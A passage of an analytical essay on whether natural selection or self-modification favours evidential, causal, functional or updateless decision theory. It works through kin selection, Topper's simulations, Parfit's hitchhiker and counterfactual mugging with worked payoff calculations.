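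The mathematics of fitness can make it look as if selection prefers EDT. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, shows that when strategies meet in a non-random way, the fitness of strategy B is

Σ pr(A | B) × payoff of B against A,

where the sum runs over the partner's possible strategies A. This has the form of evidential expected utility as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey defined it. In the donation game, it implies that cooperators do better than defectors when

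R × benefit > cost, with R = pr(C | C) − pr(C | D).

R is the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the probability that a defector's partner cooperates. In the game above, R equals r. The inequality is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton introduced to explain why animals help their relatives.

But these conditional probabilities describe averages over everyone who carries a strategy, and no carrier has to calculate them. Hamilton reached the same value by taking the payoff a cooperator would get without the extra help that comes from meeting other cooperators, and adding the extra good she does for them. Skyrms shows that the two methods agree when done correctly, because the average cooperator does as much good to other cooperators as they do to her. An animal that seemed to reason from the conditional probabilities would resemble an EDT agent, while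 one that seemed to reason in Hamilton's way would resemble a CDT agent who cares about her relatives. *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* argues that only Hamilton's version properly separates the causes involved, and explicitly draws the analogy with CDT. That argument is about how biologists should model kin selection, so even if it is right, it does not show how any animal decides.

A small real case also shows that people can reach the same choice in different ways. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter invited 20 friends and colleagues to play a donation game by post and telephone, hoping that they would cooperate because they expected one another to reason alike. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Oesterheld quotes three of the cooperators. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better having cooperated, Charles Brenner did not want to appear in an international journal as a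 defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. A process that rewarded their answers would have rewarded all three ways of choosing.

### Where the five part

The five procedures lead to different behaviour once the details of the game change. Each change could distinguish between them, but selection acts on the difference only if agents meet the changed game often.

**The copy's move is visible.** Suppose two agents know they are near copies. They draw lots, and the loser moves second, after seeing what the first did. An EDT agent who moves second keeps her 1 even if the first gave, because she already knows the copy's move and her own choice is no further evidence about it. An EDT agent who moves first knows this and does not give either, so a pair of EDT agents earns nothing. An FDT agent returns the gift, because the copy gave expecting their shared procedure to return it, so a pair of FDT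 agents earns 2 each. A pair of agents who value each other's welfare also earns 2 each, as does a pair of committed CDT agents if their commitment covers this case. The norm follower's choice depends on how the norm is worded.

Some experiments on people fit the EDT pattern. Oesterheld cites prisoner's dilemma experiments, going back to Shafir and Tversky in 1992, in which 97% of participants defected when told that the other player had defected, 84% when told that the other had cooperated, and only 63% when told nothing. Learning the other's move should weaken an evidential reason to cooperate, whereas kindness or reciprocity should make people return the favour when told that the other had cooperated. The standard explanation is that the participants were irrational, and Oesterheld leans towards thinking that people have no strong intuitions of this sort in daily life.

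Two unrelated strangers might have learned the same way of thinking from the same teacher, so that their moves match with r = 0.5. EDT and FDT agents cooperate and gain 0.5 per game. The CDT agent's commitment has no effect here, because the stranger's way of thinking is not a copy of his committed self. The agent who cares about copies or relatives has no reason to help. Hamilton pointed out that the reason like meets like does not matter for fitness, but it matters to the last two agents because their cooperation depends on a particular kind of tie.

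**The relative may be unable to make a matching choice.** A parent can give up 1 to give 3 to an infant who carries the parent's procedure with probability one half, so the expected benefit to copies of the procedure is 1.5. A self-interested EDT or FDT agent gives nothing, since the infant makes no choice that could match hers, and the self-interested committed agent has no reason to commit to such gifts. The agent who values her copies' welfare gives, and so does anyone with a suitable norm. Oesterheld makes a related point about ethics. Cooperation based on similar reasoning gives no grounds for helping young children or animals, though most people think they should help both.

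Defenders of EDT and FDT can answer that these are theories of choice, not of what to value, so their agents can care about their children. That is fair, but selection then acts on a theory and a set of preferences together, and some combinations do badly. Suppose that EDT and CDT agents both give half weight to their relatives' payoffs and play the two-sided donation game at r = 0.5 with a benefit of only 1.5. Selection does not favour cooperating, since 0.5 × 1.5 is less than the cost of 1, and the CDT agent correctly declines.

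The EDT agent cooperates. She expects to lose 0.25 herself. She expects her partner to gain 1.5 from her gift, minus 0.5 because a partner who matches her move will probably lose fitness by cooperating too. She gives this net gain of 1 half weight, and the resulting 0.5 outweighs her own loss. But cooperating still loses her 0.25 of fitness each time. She has counted the tie between them twice, first as evidence of what her partner will do and again as a reason to care about her partner. (Skyrms finds a similar error in one of Hamilton's worked examples, where it is harmless.) The FDT agent makes the same mistake. If helpless infants and games with modest benefits are both common, selection favours the CDT agent over the EDT and FDT agents, unless those two care about their infants but not about partners who can choose for themselves.

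A CDT agent who cares about her copies, adding their payoffs to her own, can also do badly. In a game Skyrms gives, two clones earn 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator earns 1. Clones always meet their own type, so cooperating clones earn more than defecting ones, and EDT and FDT agents cooperate. The CDT agent treats her clone's move as fixed, so she prefers to defect if she expects cooperation (a total of 8 against 6) and to cooperate if she expects defection (8 against 4). If each clone expects the other to cooperate, both defect and get 2.

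The difference between the procedures disappears if the clones can randomise independently. When each cooperates with probability x, they average 2 + 4x − 3x², which peaks at about 3.33 when x = 2/3. EDT and FDT agents would choose that probability, and caring clones who cooperate with it have no reason to change. This agrees with *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, a reply to Alger and Weibull, which finds that once players may randomise, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism.

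**The act only brings good news.** In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a prisoner, John, whose captors have tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light in his cell flashes green for heads or red for tails, and it is right 90% of the time. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always decides the same way.

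If John is someone who does not pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, the red light may be the rigged one, so it is weaker evidence and his estimate is between 50% and 90%. An EDT agent who fears torture enough therefore pays. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying does not affect the coin. Another version avoids the memory loss by using twins who choose alike. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the verdict on EDT depends on a disputed question about how to update when one does not know which round it is. If their answer is right, EDT agents who often met such problems would pay and gain nothing, and selection would remove them.

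Games with varying stakes count against crude norms. For example, a norm of always cooperating with partners one grew up with leaves its follower 0.25 worse off in the game with a benefit of 1.5, where agents using self-interested versions of the other procedures decline to cooperate. But a norm can acquire exceptions, and with enough of them it would match any of the other procedures in every problem that agents commonly meet.

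For each pair of theories, the table lists a problem that would have to be common for selection to separate them. Plain CDT refers to a self-interested agent without commitments, and kin-valuing CDT refers to an agent who values the welfare of her copies or relatives. The EDT, FDT and committed CDT agents are also self-interested.

| Pair | Problem that would have to be common | Which earns more there |
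|---|---|---|
| Plain CDT and EDT | one-off game with near copies, moves unseen | EDT |
| Plain CDT and FDT | the same game | FDT |
| EDT and FDT | one-off game in which a copy's move is visible | FDT |
| EDT and committed CDT | one-off game with strangers who reason alike | EDT |
| FDT and committed CDT | the same game, or a copy made before the commitment | FDT |
| EDT or FDT, and kin-valuing CDT | strangers who reason alike, or helpless kin | EDT or FDT with the strangers, kin-valuing CDT with the kin |
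| Committed CDT and kin-valuing CDT | helpless kin | kin-valuing CDT |
| A crude norm and any of the four cooperating theories | stakes that vary | the theory |

### Which of these problems are common

Helpless kin are common in any species that cares for its young, and stakes vary in every environment. We can therefore expect selection to remove followers of the crudest norms and agents who care only about themselves. That still leaves CDT agents who care about their relatives, EDT and FDT agents who care about them selectively, and followers of well-adjusted norms.

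Visible moves are also common, but mostly among agents who will meet again, and repetition changes their incentives. Suppose a partner cooperates until someone defects and never afterwards, and each round is followed by another with probability d. Cooperating throughout earns 2 per round, for an expected total of 2 / (1 − d), while defecting at once earns 3 and then nothing. Cooperating is therefore better when d exceeds one third. A plain CDT agent then cooperates because its move affects what its partner does next, and so does an EDT agent that has seen its partner's last move. The test meant to separate EDT from FDT requires a visible move that the other party can never reward or punish. If most dealings between near copies are repeated, selection may not remove even plain CDT.

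Oesterheld thinks that repeated dealings of this kind are usual among humans, and that people seldom face one-off dilemmas with someone they know to be very like them. He also notes that evolution could simply have wired creatures to cooperate with those who closely resemble them. These points weaken another of his arguments. He reasons that Earth meets many of the conditions under which cooperation based on similar reasoning could evolve, so the fact that most people do not reason that way is evidence that such reasoning matters little here. But if affection for relatives, habits of reciprocity and norms already produced the cooperation, that reasoning had little to add, and its absence would be weak evidence about how often agents faced the original problem.

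How agents treat strangers who reason alike is the most useful test for separating EDT and FDT agents from CDT agents who cooperate out of commitment or kinship. Oesterheld's main subject is an extreme case, in which the strangers live too far apart for any signal to pass between them. He writes that, in principle, evolution across the whole multiverse favours creatures who increase the fitness of agents with similar decision procedures elsewhere. He doubts that this has any practical effect, because almost no creature with human abilities or less can benefit genomes outside its own environment. Such a creature's choices towards its distant counterparts produce no extra copies of any genome, so selection does not act on those choices and they can drift.

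## The case that selection favours agents who take one box

The argument about rare problems depends on the assumption that agents seldom face the cases on which the theories disagree. The best reply is that people face looser versions of two of these cases, the transparent Newcomb problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, almost every day. Lenders, employers and friends judge whether someone will keep their word, and they act on that judgement before the person has had a chance to do so.

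### Trust as a prediction problem

A traveller who has lost her wallet asks a stranger for the fare home and promises to post the money back. Getting home is worth B to her, and repaying costs her c. The stranger lends the money only if he expects her to repay, and he cannot trace her afterwards. As in Parfit's hitchhiker, a self-interested CDT or EDT agent keeps the money once home, and an FDT agent repays.

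Suppose the stranger judges correctly with probability p, whichever sort of person he is looking at. A traveller who would repay can expect p(B − c), and one who would not can expect (1 − p)B. Repaying is the better policy when

B / c > p / (2p − 1).

The payoffs of the transparent Newcomb problem give the same condition, with the large sum as B and the small one as c.

| How often the judge is right | Being trusted must be worth more than |
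|---|---|
| 51% | 25.5 × c |
| 55% | 5.5 × c |
| 60% | 3 × c |
| 70% | 1.75 × c |
| 90% | 1.13 × c |
| 99% | 1.01 × c |

So the judge can be far less accurate than Newcomb's predictor. In Topper's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver is only 70% accurate, yet agents who would pay lose $300,700 on average, while agents who would refuse lose $700,000.

Game theorists usually explain honesty between self-interested people by reputation: someone forgoes a gain today so that others will trust her later. Topper adds that if other people can read an agent's intentions even slightly, planning to cheat also harms her immediately. The hitchhiker who plans not to pay, for example, loses the lift itself. A CDT agent in the desert would gladly bind himself to pay, but doing so is difficult and usually expensive. An FDT agent doesn't need to, because she will want to pay when the time comes.

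If this is right, step 3 of the argument about rare problems fails for these two cases, because people would meet them almost every day, far too often for drift to outweigh selection.

### Topper's simulations

Topper tested these ideas in a computer model. In each generation, his agents play a number of rounds and the program totals their earnings. It then copies 1% of the agents, mostly high earners, removes 1%, mostly low earners, and switches one agent in a thousand to a random type.

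One run used the transparent Newcomb problem and 3,000 agents, half of them CDT and half FDT. In each of 100 generations, every agent faced the problem 100 times. As in the earlier drift calculation, the prizes were 10,000 and 1,000 and the predictor was 99% accurate. FDT agents therefore averaged 9,910 a round against 1,100 for CDT agents, and they took over the population.

A ninefold difference in earnings makes selection very strong. When the two types are equally common, FDT agents receive about 90% of the copies and account for about 10% of the deaths, so their share rises by roughly 0.8 percentage points in a generation. By this arithmetic, they pass 90% of the population after about 60 generations. The starting point hardly matters. Topper reports that a population that starts with no FDT agents, and can gain them only by random switching, looks the same after 200 generations.

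He then drew the two sums at random between 1 and 1,000,000, with the larger always in the large box, and the predictor's accuracy at random between 50% and 100%. FDT quickly dominated in three of the first six runs. The lowest accuracy among those three was 68.9%.

The condition above explains why FDT does not always win. Suppose the predictor is right 55% of the time and the boxes hold 2,000 and 1,000. Agents who leave the small box average 1,550 and agents who take both average 1,900. An FDT agent works this out and takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. The two types then earn the same, so their shares change only through chance and random switching. If the two sums are independent draws, leaving the small box earns more in about 61% of such worlds, so three wins in six is close to what one would expect.

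The prisoner's dilemma run had 10,000 agents. Two cooperators earned 7 each, two defectors earned 4 each, and a lone defector earned 10 while the cooperator got 1. The population began with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators, and CDT agents, who always defect. Before choosing, each player received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperated if the signal was "FDT" and defected otherwise. In the first generation, FDT agents averaged 6.8 per game, against 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators.

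FDT agents do slightly worse than CDT agents against the other two types, because they sometimes misread the signal and cooperate by mistake. Their whole advantage comes from meeting one another. Two FDT agents who meet average 6.7 each, while a CDT agent who meets an FDT agent averages 4.3.

The advantage therefore depends on the signal. If it is right with probability p, cooperating on an "FDT" signal gains 6p − 3 when the partner really is an FDT agent and loses 3 when the partner is anyone else. With the three types equally common, cooperating pays when

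p × (6p − 3) > (1 − p) × 3,

which means when p exceeds about 0.71. Once selection has nearly eliminated the unconditional cooperators and the other two types are level, the threshold falls to about 0.64. The simulations agree. At 0.6 and below, Topper's FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents, and at around 0.65 they eventually took over.

He also started one population with nine CDT agents for every FDT agent. FDT agents still won, but he reports that they began to cooperate with one another only when the two types were about equally common. Until then they defected and earned the same as CDT agents, so random switching, not higher payoffs, made them common enough to start cooperating. When Topper turned the switching off, the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

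In Topper's last game, players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, choosing from 0 to 100. Some guess at random, and others try to work out the answer. In the first round CDT agents guess 23.68 and FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right. FDT settles at about 78% of the population and CDT at 22%, because once the random guessers have gone, everyone guesses 0 and the two types earn the same. This is the weakest of the three results because the CDT agents ignore each other when they estimate the average, which Topper concedes makes them rather shallow. In a crowd of 10,000 no single guess moves the average much, so a CDT agent with an accurate forecast of the others would do as well as an FDT agent.

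### What the simulations assume

In the box simulation, the agents do nothing except meet a predictor, 100 times in every generation. The simulation therefore shows what happens when the problem is common, a result both sides accept, but it cannot show whether the problem is common. If the same agents met the predictor in one life out of 9,000 and otherwise earned their living in ordinary ways, the outcome would be nearly random.

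Topper leaves EDT out because of what he calls its problems and its unpopularity. This makes little difference in the transparent Newcomb problem, where an EDT agent who can see the money also takes both boxes and would lose along with CDT. It matters more in the prisoner's dilemma, where an EDT agent would also cooperate with her own kind. The prisoner's dilemma run shows the value of cooperating with agents who reason alike, which does not favour FDT over EDT.

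The more serious omission is an agent with no decision theory. Suppose Topper had added agents who followed a fixed rule of never taking the small box when the large one is full. They would have earned exactly as much as the FDT agents, so drift would have determined the mix of the two among the survivors. Much the same is true of the prisoner's dilemma, where a fixed rule of cooperating with anyone who gives off the right signal would produce the same moves as the FDT agents make.

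Random payoffs don't remove the difficulty, because Topper drew them once for each run. The sums and the predictor's accuracy stay the same within a run, so one of two fixed habits, always taking both boxes or always leaving the small one, matches FDT exactly. The FDT agent's calculation would give it an advantage only if the stakes and the accuracy varied within a single life. Neither fixed habit would then do as well, though a habit with an exception, such as keeping one's word to shrewd people but not to gullible ones, would come close.

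Topper's section on realism is in effect his reply to the complaint about frequency. He points out that poker players would study only the cards if they could not read one another's faces. Some biologists and anthropologists think that the need to detect and conceal lies drove the evolution of human intelligence, an idea called the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. Topper concludes that humans are partly transparent to one another, and adds that artificial agents able to read each other's source code would be more so. He claims that his conditions, in which people treat the trustworthy somewhat better and can recognise them somewhat better than chance, describe a good deal of human interaction.

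This is a convincing argument that prediction is common, but weaker evidence of how accurate the predictions are. A poker player's face mostly reveals her current hand and nerves, whereas the stranger with the train fare needs to know what the traveller will do next week. Poker players also train themselves to hide their reactions, and a species that evolved both to detect lies and to conceal them may not have become easy to read.

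The effect of concealment is simple to work out. If honest people get the fare with probability h and cheats with probability k, honesty pays when

k / h < 1 − c / B.

If B is ten times c, selection favours honesty as long as cheats get the fare less than 90% as often as honest people. If cheats learn to look just as honest, they gain c more than honest people each time someone trusts them, so selection favours cheating however often the situation arises.

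Many everyday cases also fail to distinguish the theories, because cheating has consequences later. Most people lend to someone they will see again or can take to court, and a CDT agent repays then too. The theories differ in one-off, unenforceable cases where the person deciding whether to trust the agent can tell something about its intentions. Such cases surely exist, but nobody seems to have measured how common they are.

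Topper's account of why humans are trustworthy also supports the other side. He says that one way to look trustworthy is to be trustworthy, and that evolution or culture may have made norms such as honour part of how people choose. But someone who repays the stranger because cheating would shame her is not following FDT. She could be a CDT agent with a strong dislike of breaking promises.

The transparent Newcomb problem and Parfit's hitchhiker have the same payoffs, and Topper treats them as the same game, but they differ for someone who keeps promises. She has made a promise to the driver, who saved her life, but none to the predictor. If everyday trust selected for honour, it selected directly for paying the driver, and it would favour taking one box only if honour happened to extend to that case.

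### Natural selection as the driver

The forum post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* extends the claim that prediction is common to natural selection. It compares selection to the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, and every living creature to a hitchhiker who has already had the lift. A mind faces the question of whether to care for its children only if its ancestors, who had much the same genes, cared for theirs, because lineages that neglected their children died out.

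The post sets out two explanations of why parents make sacrifices for their children. The first is that parents value their children's welfare as well as their own. The second is that parents value only their own welfare, but selection has given them a decision theory that recommends the sacrifice even though it brings them no future benefit. Both explanations predict the same behaviour. The post favours the second because it assumes fewer values and is therefore simpler, though it does not deny that parents love their children. The feeling that one simply *ought* to do something would then be how such a decision theory feels from the inside.

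This is also supposed to explain a finding about moral argument. When experimenters design a dilemma in which an act has no harmful consequences, people often still say they just know the act is wrong. The philosopher Joshua Greene took this as a sign of poor reasoning. The post suggests that selection may have favoured some acts with no future benefit, and that people would then feel drawn to such acts without being able to justify them.

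The first commenter disliked the approach and told the hitchhiker story without any new decision theory. The hitchhiker promises to pay. The driver, who is not omniscient, reads her body language and judges that she is probably sincere. Once in the city she pays, because breaking a promise would hurt her more than losing the money. On this view, selection left people with ordinary decision theory and adjusted other traits instead, making them poor liars, good readers of faces and averse to breaking their word. Parents likewise want their children to do well.

 

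Simplicity does not clearly favour the post's version. Fondness for one's children is one extra preference, while a decision theory that responds to links other than cause and effect needs a way to find those links, which is still an open problem for FDT.

The comparison with the driver is also loose. Parfit's driver predicts what the hitchhiker will do, whereas selection only preserves the results of what ancestors did. For example, the first parent in a species to care for her young received no care from her own parents, so she isn't giving care in return for her upbringing, as the hitchhiker gives money in return for a lift. A chance change in her psychology made her caring, and it spread because her offspring survived more often. The poster accepted this in the discussion, but argued that later generations still behave as if they were giving care in return for their upbringing.

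Another participant raised the problem of fakes, since a creature that deceives the driver does better than one that pays him. Asked which decision theories would get through the filter, the poster replied that the hitchhiker's reasons make no difference. The driver will rescue her whether she would pay from honour, gratitude or fear of hellfire. The poster thus conceded that the filter does not select FDT specifically.

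Even a close analogy would not extend to rare problems. A driver can respond to what a hitchhiker would do in a city she has never visited, but selection responds only to what ancestors did in situations they met. It can "predict" how a parent will treat her children because millions of earlier parents had children, but there is no such record of choices about glass boxes.

### Who does better, and by which measure

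Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, questions the claim that FDT agents do better. Two-boxers earn more when both boxes are full. CDT agents also do better once a blackmailer is demanding $1 to keep a ruinous secret, since they pay the dollar and FDT agents accept ruin. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each type ends up in each situation, since blackmailers tend to avoid people who are known not to pay.

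Schwarz thinks it reasonable to count this way if the question is which rule an engineer should build into an agent to maximise its lifetime score. He warns that the answer still depends on the surroundings, because someone might punish FDT agents and reward CDT agents. In a January 2019 reply to a comment, he agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents on a population average. He denied that this average is the right test of a decision theory, and preferred to compare results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. He added that he could not prove his test was better.

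We don't need to choose between the tests to ask which behaviour spreads. Selection works on the population average, so Schwarz's concession is a reason to expect one-boxers to spread, at least among selfish agents in a world with enough predictors. It doesn't settle whether they choose rationally.

One of his examples shows how much the two questions can differ. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that it would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and FDT agents in this position lead much worse lives than CDT agents, who remain childless.

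Schwarz offers this as a case against FDT. It has nearly the same structure as the forum post's story about parents, in which people are born only if they act as their ancestors did. Selection favours the miserable fathers, because they have descendants and the contented CDT agents have none. An agent's welfare affects its fitness only so far as it affects how many copies it leaves. Selection would equally favour any other procedure that led people to have children.

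Schwarz accepts that problems structured like blackmail, or like a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, are arguably common and were so throughout human evolution. But he denies that selection had to change how people decide, because it could have changed what they want instead. Someone with enough pride would rather be ruined than submit to a blackmailer, so refusing is rational for her even under CDT, and blackmailers who know this leave her alone. A prisoner who cares about her copy's sentence as much as her own stays silent for a similar reason.

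Schwarz writes that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. This agent would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz doesn't see that as a great drawback because the situation "practically never arises in worlds like ours". Topper could answer that it arises whenever one person trusts another. But in those cases there is somebody to care about, so Schwarz's agent would usually honour that trust.

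## Whether selection or self-modification produces agents who pay in a counterfactual mugging

An honest traveller gets her fare before she repays it, and Parfit's hitchhiker gets the lift before he pays the driver, so both actually benefit from being the sort of agent who pays. Counterfactual mugging is a harder case for the view that selection favours FDT's answers. An agent who hands Omega $100 after tails gets nothing for it, because the $10,000 that would have justified her policy comes only after heads. Whether selection favours paying depends on how many coins are tossed and which agents share them.

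### Many coins or one

Suppose everyone earns $100,000 from ordinary work, income determines how many copies an agent leaves, and Omega visits each agent once. Refusers always end up with $100,000. Payers end up with $110,000 after heads and $99,900 after tails.

If Omega tosses a separate coin for each agent, about half the payers in a large population get heads, and payers average $104,950. Their share of the population rises from 50% to 51.2% in one generation, and from 1% to 99% in about 190. A payer who gets tails still leaves slightly fewer copies than a refuser, but her policy spreads because other payers got heads. Similarly, most people who buy insurance get nothing back for their premiums, yet as a group they may do better than people without cover. People find paying Omega more natural if he is a regular feature of the world, and selection also favours paying in that setting, provided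 he visits often enough. In a population of 10,000, drift begins to outweigh the payers' advantage when fewer than about one life in 500 includes a visit.

Now suppose that Omega tosses one coin per generation and applies the result to everybody. In a heads generation, the ratio of payers to refusers grows by a factor of 1.1. In a tails generation, it shrinks by a factor of 0.999. These factors multiply, so after n generations with h heads the ratio has changed by

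1.1^h × 0.999^(n − h).

In the long run about half the tosses are heads, so the average growth factor per generation is the geometric mean, √(1.1 × 0.999) ≈ 1.048. Payers still spread almost as quickly as they do with separate coins. One heads makes up for about 95 tails, so after ten generations payers have lost ground only if all ten tosses were tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

The geometric mean matters more when the stakes are large compared with income. Suppose that Omega asks for $50,000 and offers $60,000. With separate coins, payers average $105,000 and spread. With a shared coin, the ratio of payers to refusers is multiplied by 1.6 after heads and by 0.5 after tails. One of each leaves it at 0.8 of what it was, so payers die out. In general, if B is ordinary income, c the sum Omega asks for and G the prize, payers win with a shared coin only when

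B > cG / (G − c).

This requires an income above about $101 for the original sums and more than $300,000 for the larger ones. An updateless agent who values every dollar equally would accept the larger bargain in either world, and the shared coin would eliminate her. Updateless choice therefore doesn't always match what selection favours, even when Omega visits every generation.

Suppose that Omega tosses a single coin once, for everyone, and it lands tails. The payers' share falls from 50% to 49.975%. If Omega never returns, payers and refusers then earn the same, and chance determines their later shares. The loss is tiny, since in a population of 10,000 chance typically moves the share by about twenty times as much in one generation. But selection never favours the payers either. Had the coin landed heads, their share would have risen to 52.4%, so before the toss it was correct to expect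 payers to gain on average. That expected gain doesn't increase their share, because the number of copies agents leave depends on the payoffs they actually receive.

Payers do worse if Omega keeps returning and reusing the same old coin flip, which landed tails. They lose 0.1% each generation and fall from half the population to 1% in about 4,600 generations.

| Coin | Payers' growth relative to refusers, per generation | Result |
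|---|---|---|
| One for each agent | 1.0495 | payers take over |
| A new one for each generation | about 1.048 in the long run | payers take over |
| One toss, tails, no return | 0.999 once, then 1 | a small loss, then drift |
| One toss, tails, Omega returns every generation | 0.999 | payers die out |

Selection thus averages only over outcomes that actually occur somewhere in the population or its history. The earlier calculations for problems with predictors averaged over everything the predictor might do, so they are a good guide to fitness only when there are enough encounters for the possible outcomes to occur in roughly their expected proportions.

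Nesov seems to have wanted the single-coin version. A postscript to *Counterfactual Mugging* makes the deal unique and the coin deterministic, so that it lands the same way in nearly all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that interpretation, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Without the postscript, a payer could take comfort that other versions of her were collecting the $10,000. But selection within the tails branch still would not favour her, because copies don't cross between branches. Payers would have an advantage only in a count of agents across all branches.

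### Rewriting oneself in advance

A planner can take the heads outcome into account before the toss, even if it never occurs. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay when Omega asks, although both would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. Nesov describes an agent who signs a contract with a third party under which she loses $1,000 if she ever refuses Omega. After tails, paying costs her $100 and refusing costs $1,000, so even a CDT agent pays. A machine that can edit its own program can rewrite itself to pay, without a contract.

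Self-modification seems to determine behaviour that selection leaves undetermined. If an agent thinks it has a probability m of meeting Omega, and the coin toss and prediction haven't happened yet, becoming a payer is worth $4,950 × m to it. At one chance in 10,000 that is about 50 cents, which is enough reason to self-modify if the edit is free. In a population of 10,000, selection would leave behaviour in a problem that rare almost entirely to drift.

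With self-modification, the result depends on how often the agent believes Omega turns up, rather than on the actual frequency. An agent rewrites itself to refuse if it thinks there is more than about a one-in-three chance of meeting No-mega, who rewards refusers, instead of Omega. An agent that has never thought of either leaves its program alone. Experience can correct these beliefs only if some such beings actually appear.

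The result also depends on which decision theory the agent had when it rewrote itself. CDT counts only what an edit can cause, so the date of the edit matters. Suppose Omega predicts the agent's behaviour by scanning its program. The agent edits itself on 1 June, and Omega asks for the money on 2 July, after the coin lands tails.

| Omega's dates | CDT agent after its edit | EDT agent after its edit | Agent that was updateless from the start |
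|---|---|---|---|
| Scan on 1 May, toss on 1 July | refuses | pays | pays |
| Scan on 10 June, toss on 1 July | pays | pays | pays |
| Toss on 1 May, agent learns of tails on 15 May, scan on 10 June | refuses | refuses | pays |

In the first row, the CDT agent reasons on 1 June that its edit cannot change a scan from May, so the only effect of being a payer would be to lose $100 if the coin landed tails. The EDT agent treats its edit as evidence of what the scan showed, assuming it can't already work that out. In the second row, the edit affects the scan, and both agents become payers. In the third, both already know the coin landed tails and have nothing to gain. The updateless agent judges its policies by the beliefs it had before 15 May.

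If the CDT agent had edited itself on 1 April, it would have become an agent that pays in all three rows. Two agents with the same decision theory and values can therefore end up with different policies because one edited itself later than the other.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, make the same point with a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. A CDT agent that can edit itself before being copied makes itself a cooperator, like the committed CDT agent in the donation game. If it is copied first, neither copy makes the edit later, because each regards the other's choice as independent of its own. Copying changes the hypothetical situations the agent compares, but not its preferences.

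They conclude that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to do well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after the edit, but would still do badly in those that began earlier. The Arbital entry *Son of CDT* describes the edited agent as acting as if it controlled only things that correlate with its choices *and* are causal consequences of its creation. The date is therefore only a rough guide to which problems it handles well. If someone copied the old program on 1 May and analysed the copy on 10 June, the edited agent would ignore the analysis even if the edit took place between those dates. Any agents it builds inherit the same starting point, so the timing of the first edit can affect a whole line of successors.

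This limit can cost an agent a lot of money, as in a case Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original program. He can release a virus that will cost himself and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent can edit itself after he gets the program and before he decides. A CDT agent doesn't, because it reasons that his prediction depends on the old copy, which editing itself won't change, and that if the demand comes, losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this reasoning and sends the demand. On one way of drawing the causal links, the agent would pay $49 million to stop anyone from making it refuse.

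Selection doesn't have this blind spot. If researchers routinely blackmailed agents on the basis of inherited programs, agents already disposed to refuse would get fewer demands and leave more copies, regardless of when anyone made the forecast. But selection has this effect only if the blackmail happens often. An agent that rewrites itself can prepare for a problem that nobody has met, but only within the limits of its original theory. If the rarity of a problem leaves agents' original theories to chance, self-modification passes the effects of that chance on to their successors.

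Many people who favour updateless choice expect it to be stable, meaning that an updateless agent would see no reason to rewrite itself as anything else. Theorems that prove this kind of stability are called tiling theorems. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a forum essay on the limits of updateless choice, treats stability as a conjecture because its author knows of no such theorem. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory. Even a full proof would show only that agents who are already updateless would stay that way.

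### The same coin every week

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* also considers what an updateless agent should do if Omega returns every week and always uses the original coin toss. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100 each week and promises never to stop. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000 in every week in which he predicted that she would have paid after tails. An updateless agent who values every dollar equally, and cares somewhat less about later weeks than earlier ones, pays every time. If paying once was a good bargain, so is always paying. By the hundredth week she has paid $10,000 because of a result she has known since the first week.

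Many people who would pay a single time begin to feel foolish at this point. The feeling is stronger if Omega uses a binary digit of a mathematical constant such as pi instead of a coin. The digit could never have been different, and the agent was uncertain about it only because she hadn't calculated it. An agent who computed the digit before settling on a policy would refuse to pay if it came out against her, while a slower agent would pay, so how fast an agent thinks can affect which policy she commits to.

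The essay's main worry is about learning. When philosophers state the problem, they give the agent the right beliefs, that the coin was fair and that Omega is honest. A real agent has to discover that it is in such a situation, so it must start with a broad range of possibilities, some of them strange. Suppose an agent initially gives a 50% chance to living on Earth, where Omega makes his offer once, and a 50% chance to living on Lizard World, where lizards disapprove of updateless choice and pay a reward R to anyone who would refuse Omega. Being a payer is then worth 0.5 × $4,950, and being a refuser is worth 0.5 × R. If R is more than $4,950, the updateless agent refuses Omega on Earth. She still refuses after fifty years of seeing no lizards, because her policy depends on her initial beliefs, which nothing she observes can change.

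The essay proposes a compromise called Eventual Learning, in which the agent chooses updatelessly, using beliefs that include everything it had learned up to some earlier point, which keeps moving forward. With a lag of one year, the agent pays when Omega tosses a new coin and asks for money the same week, because a year earlier it did not know how the coin would land. If Omega returns every week about the same toss, the agent pays for a year, about $5,200 in total, and then stops. By the same rule, it stops worrying about lizards after a year on Earth.

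The lagging agent's behaviour is close to what selection favours. Selection favours agents who pay when each problem uses a fresh coin toss, and gradually reduces their numbers when the same tails result is used repeatedly. The exception is a single toss that lands tails and never recurs, where the lagging agent pays but selection slightly favours refusing.

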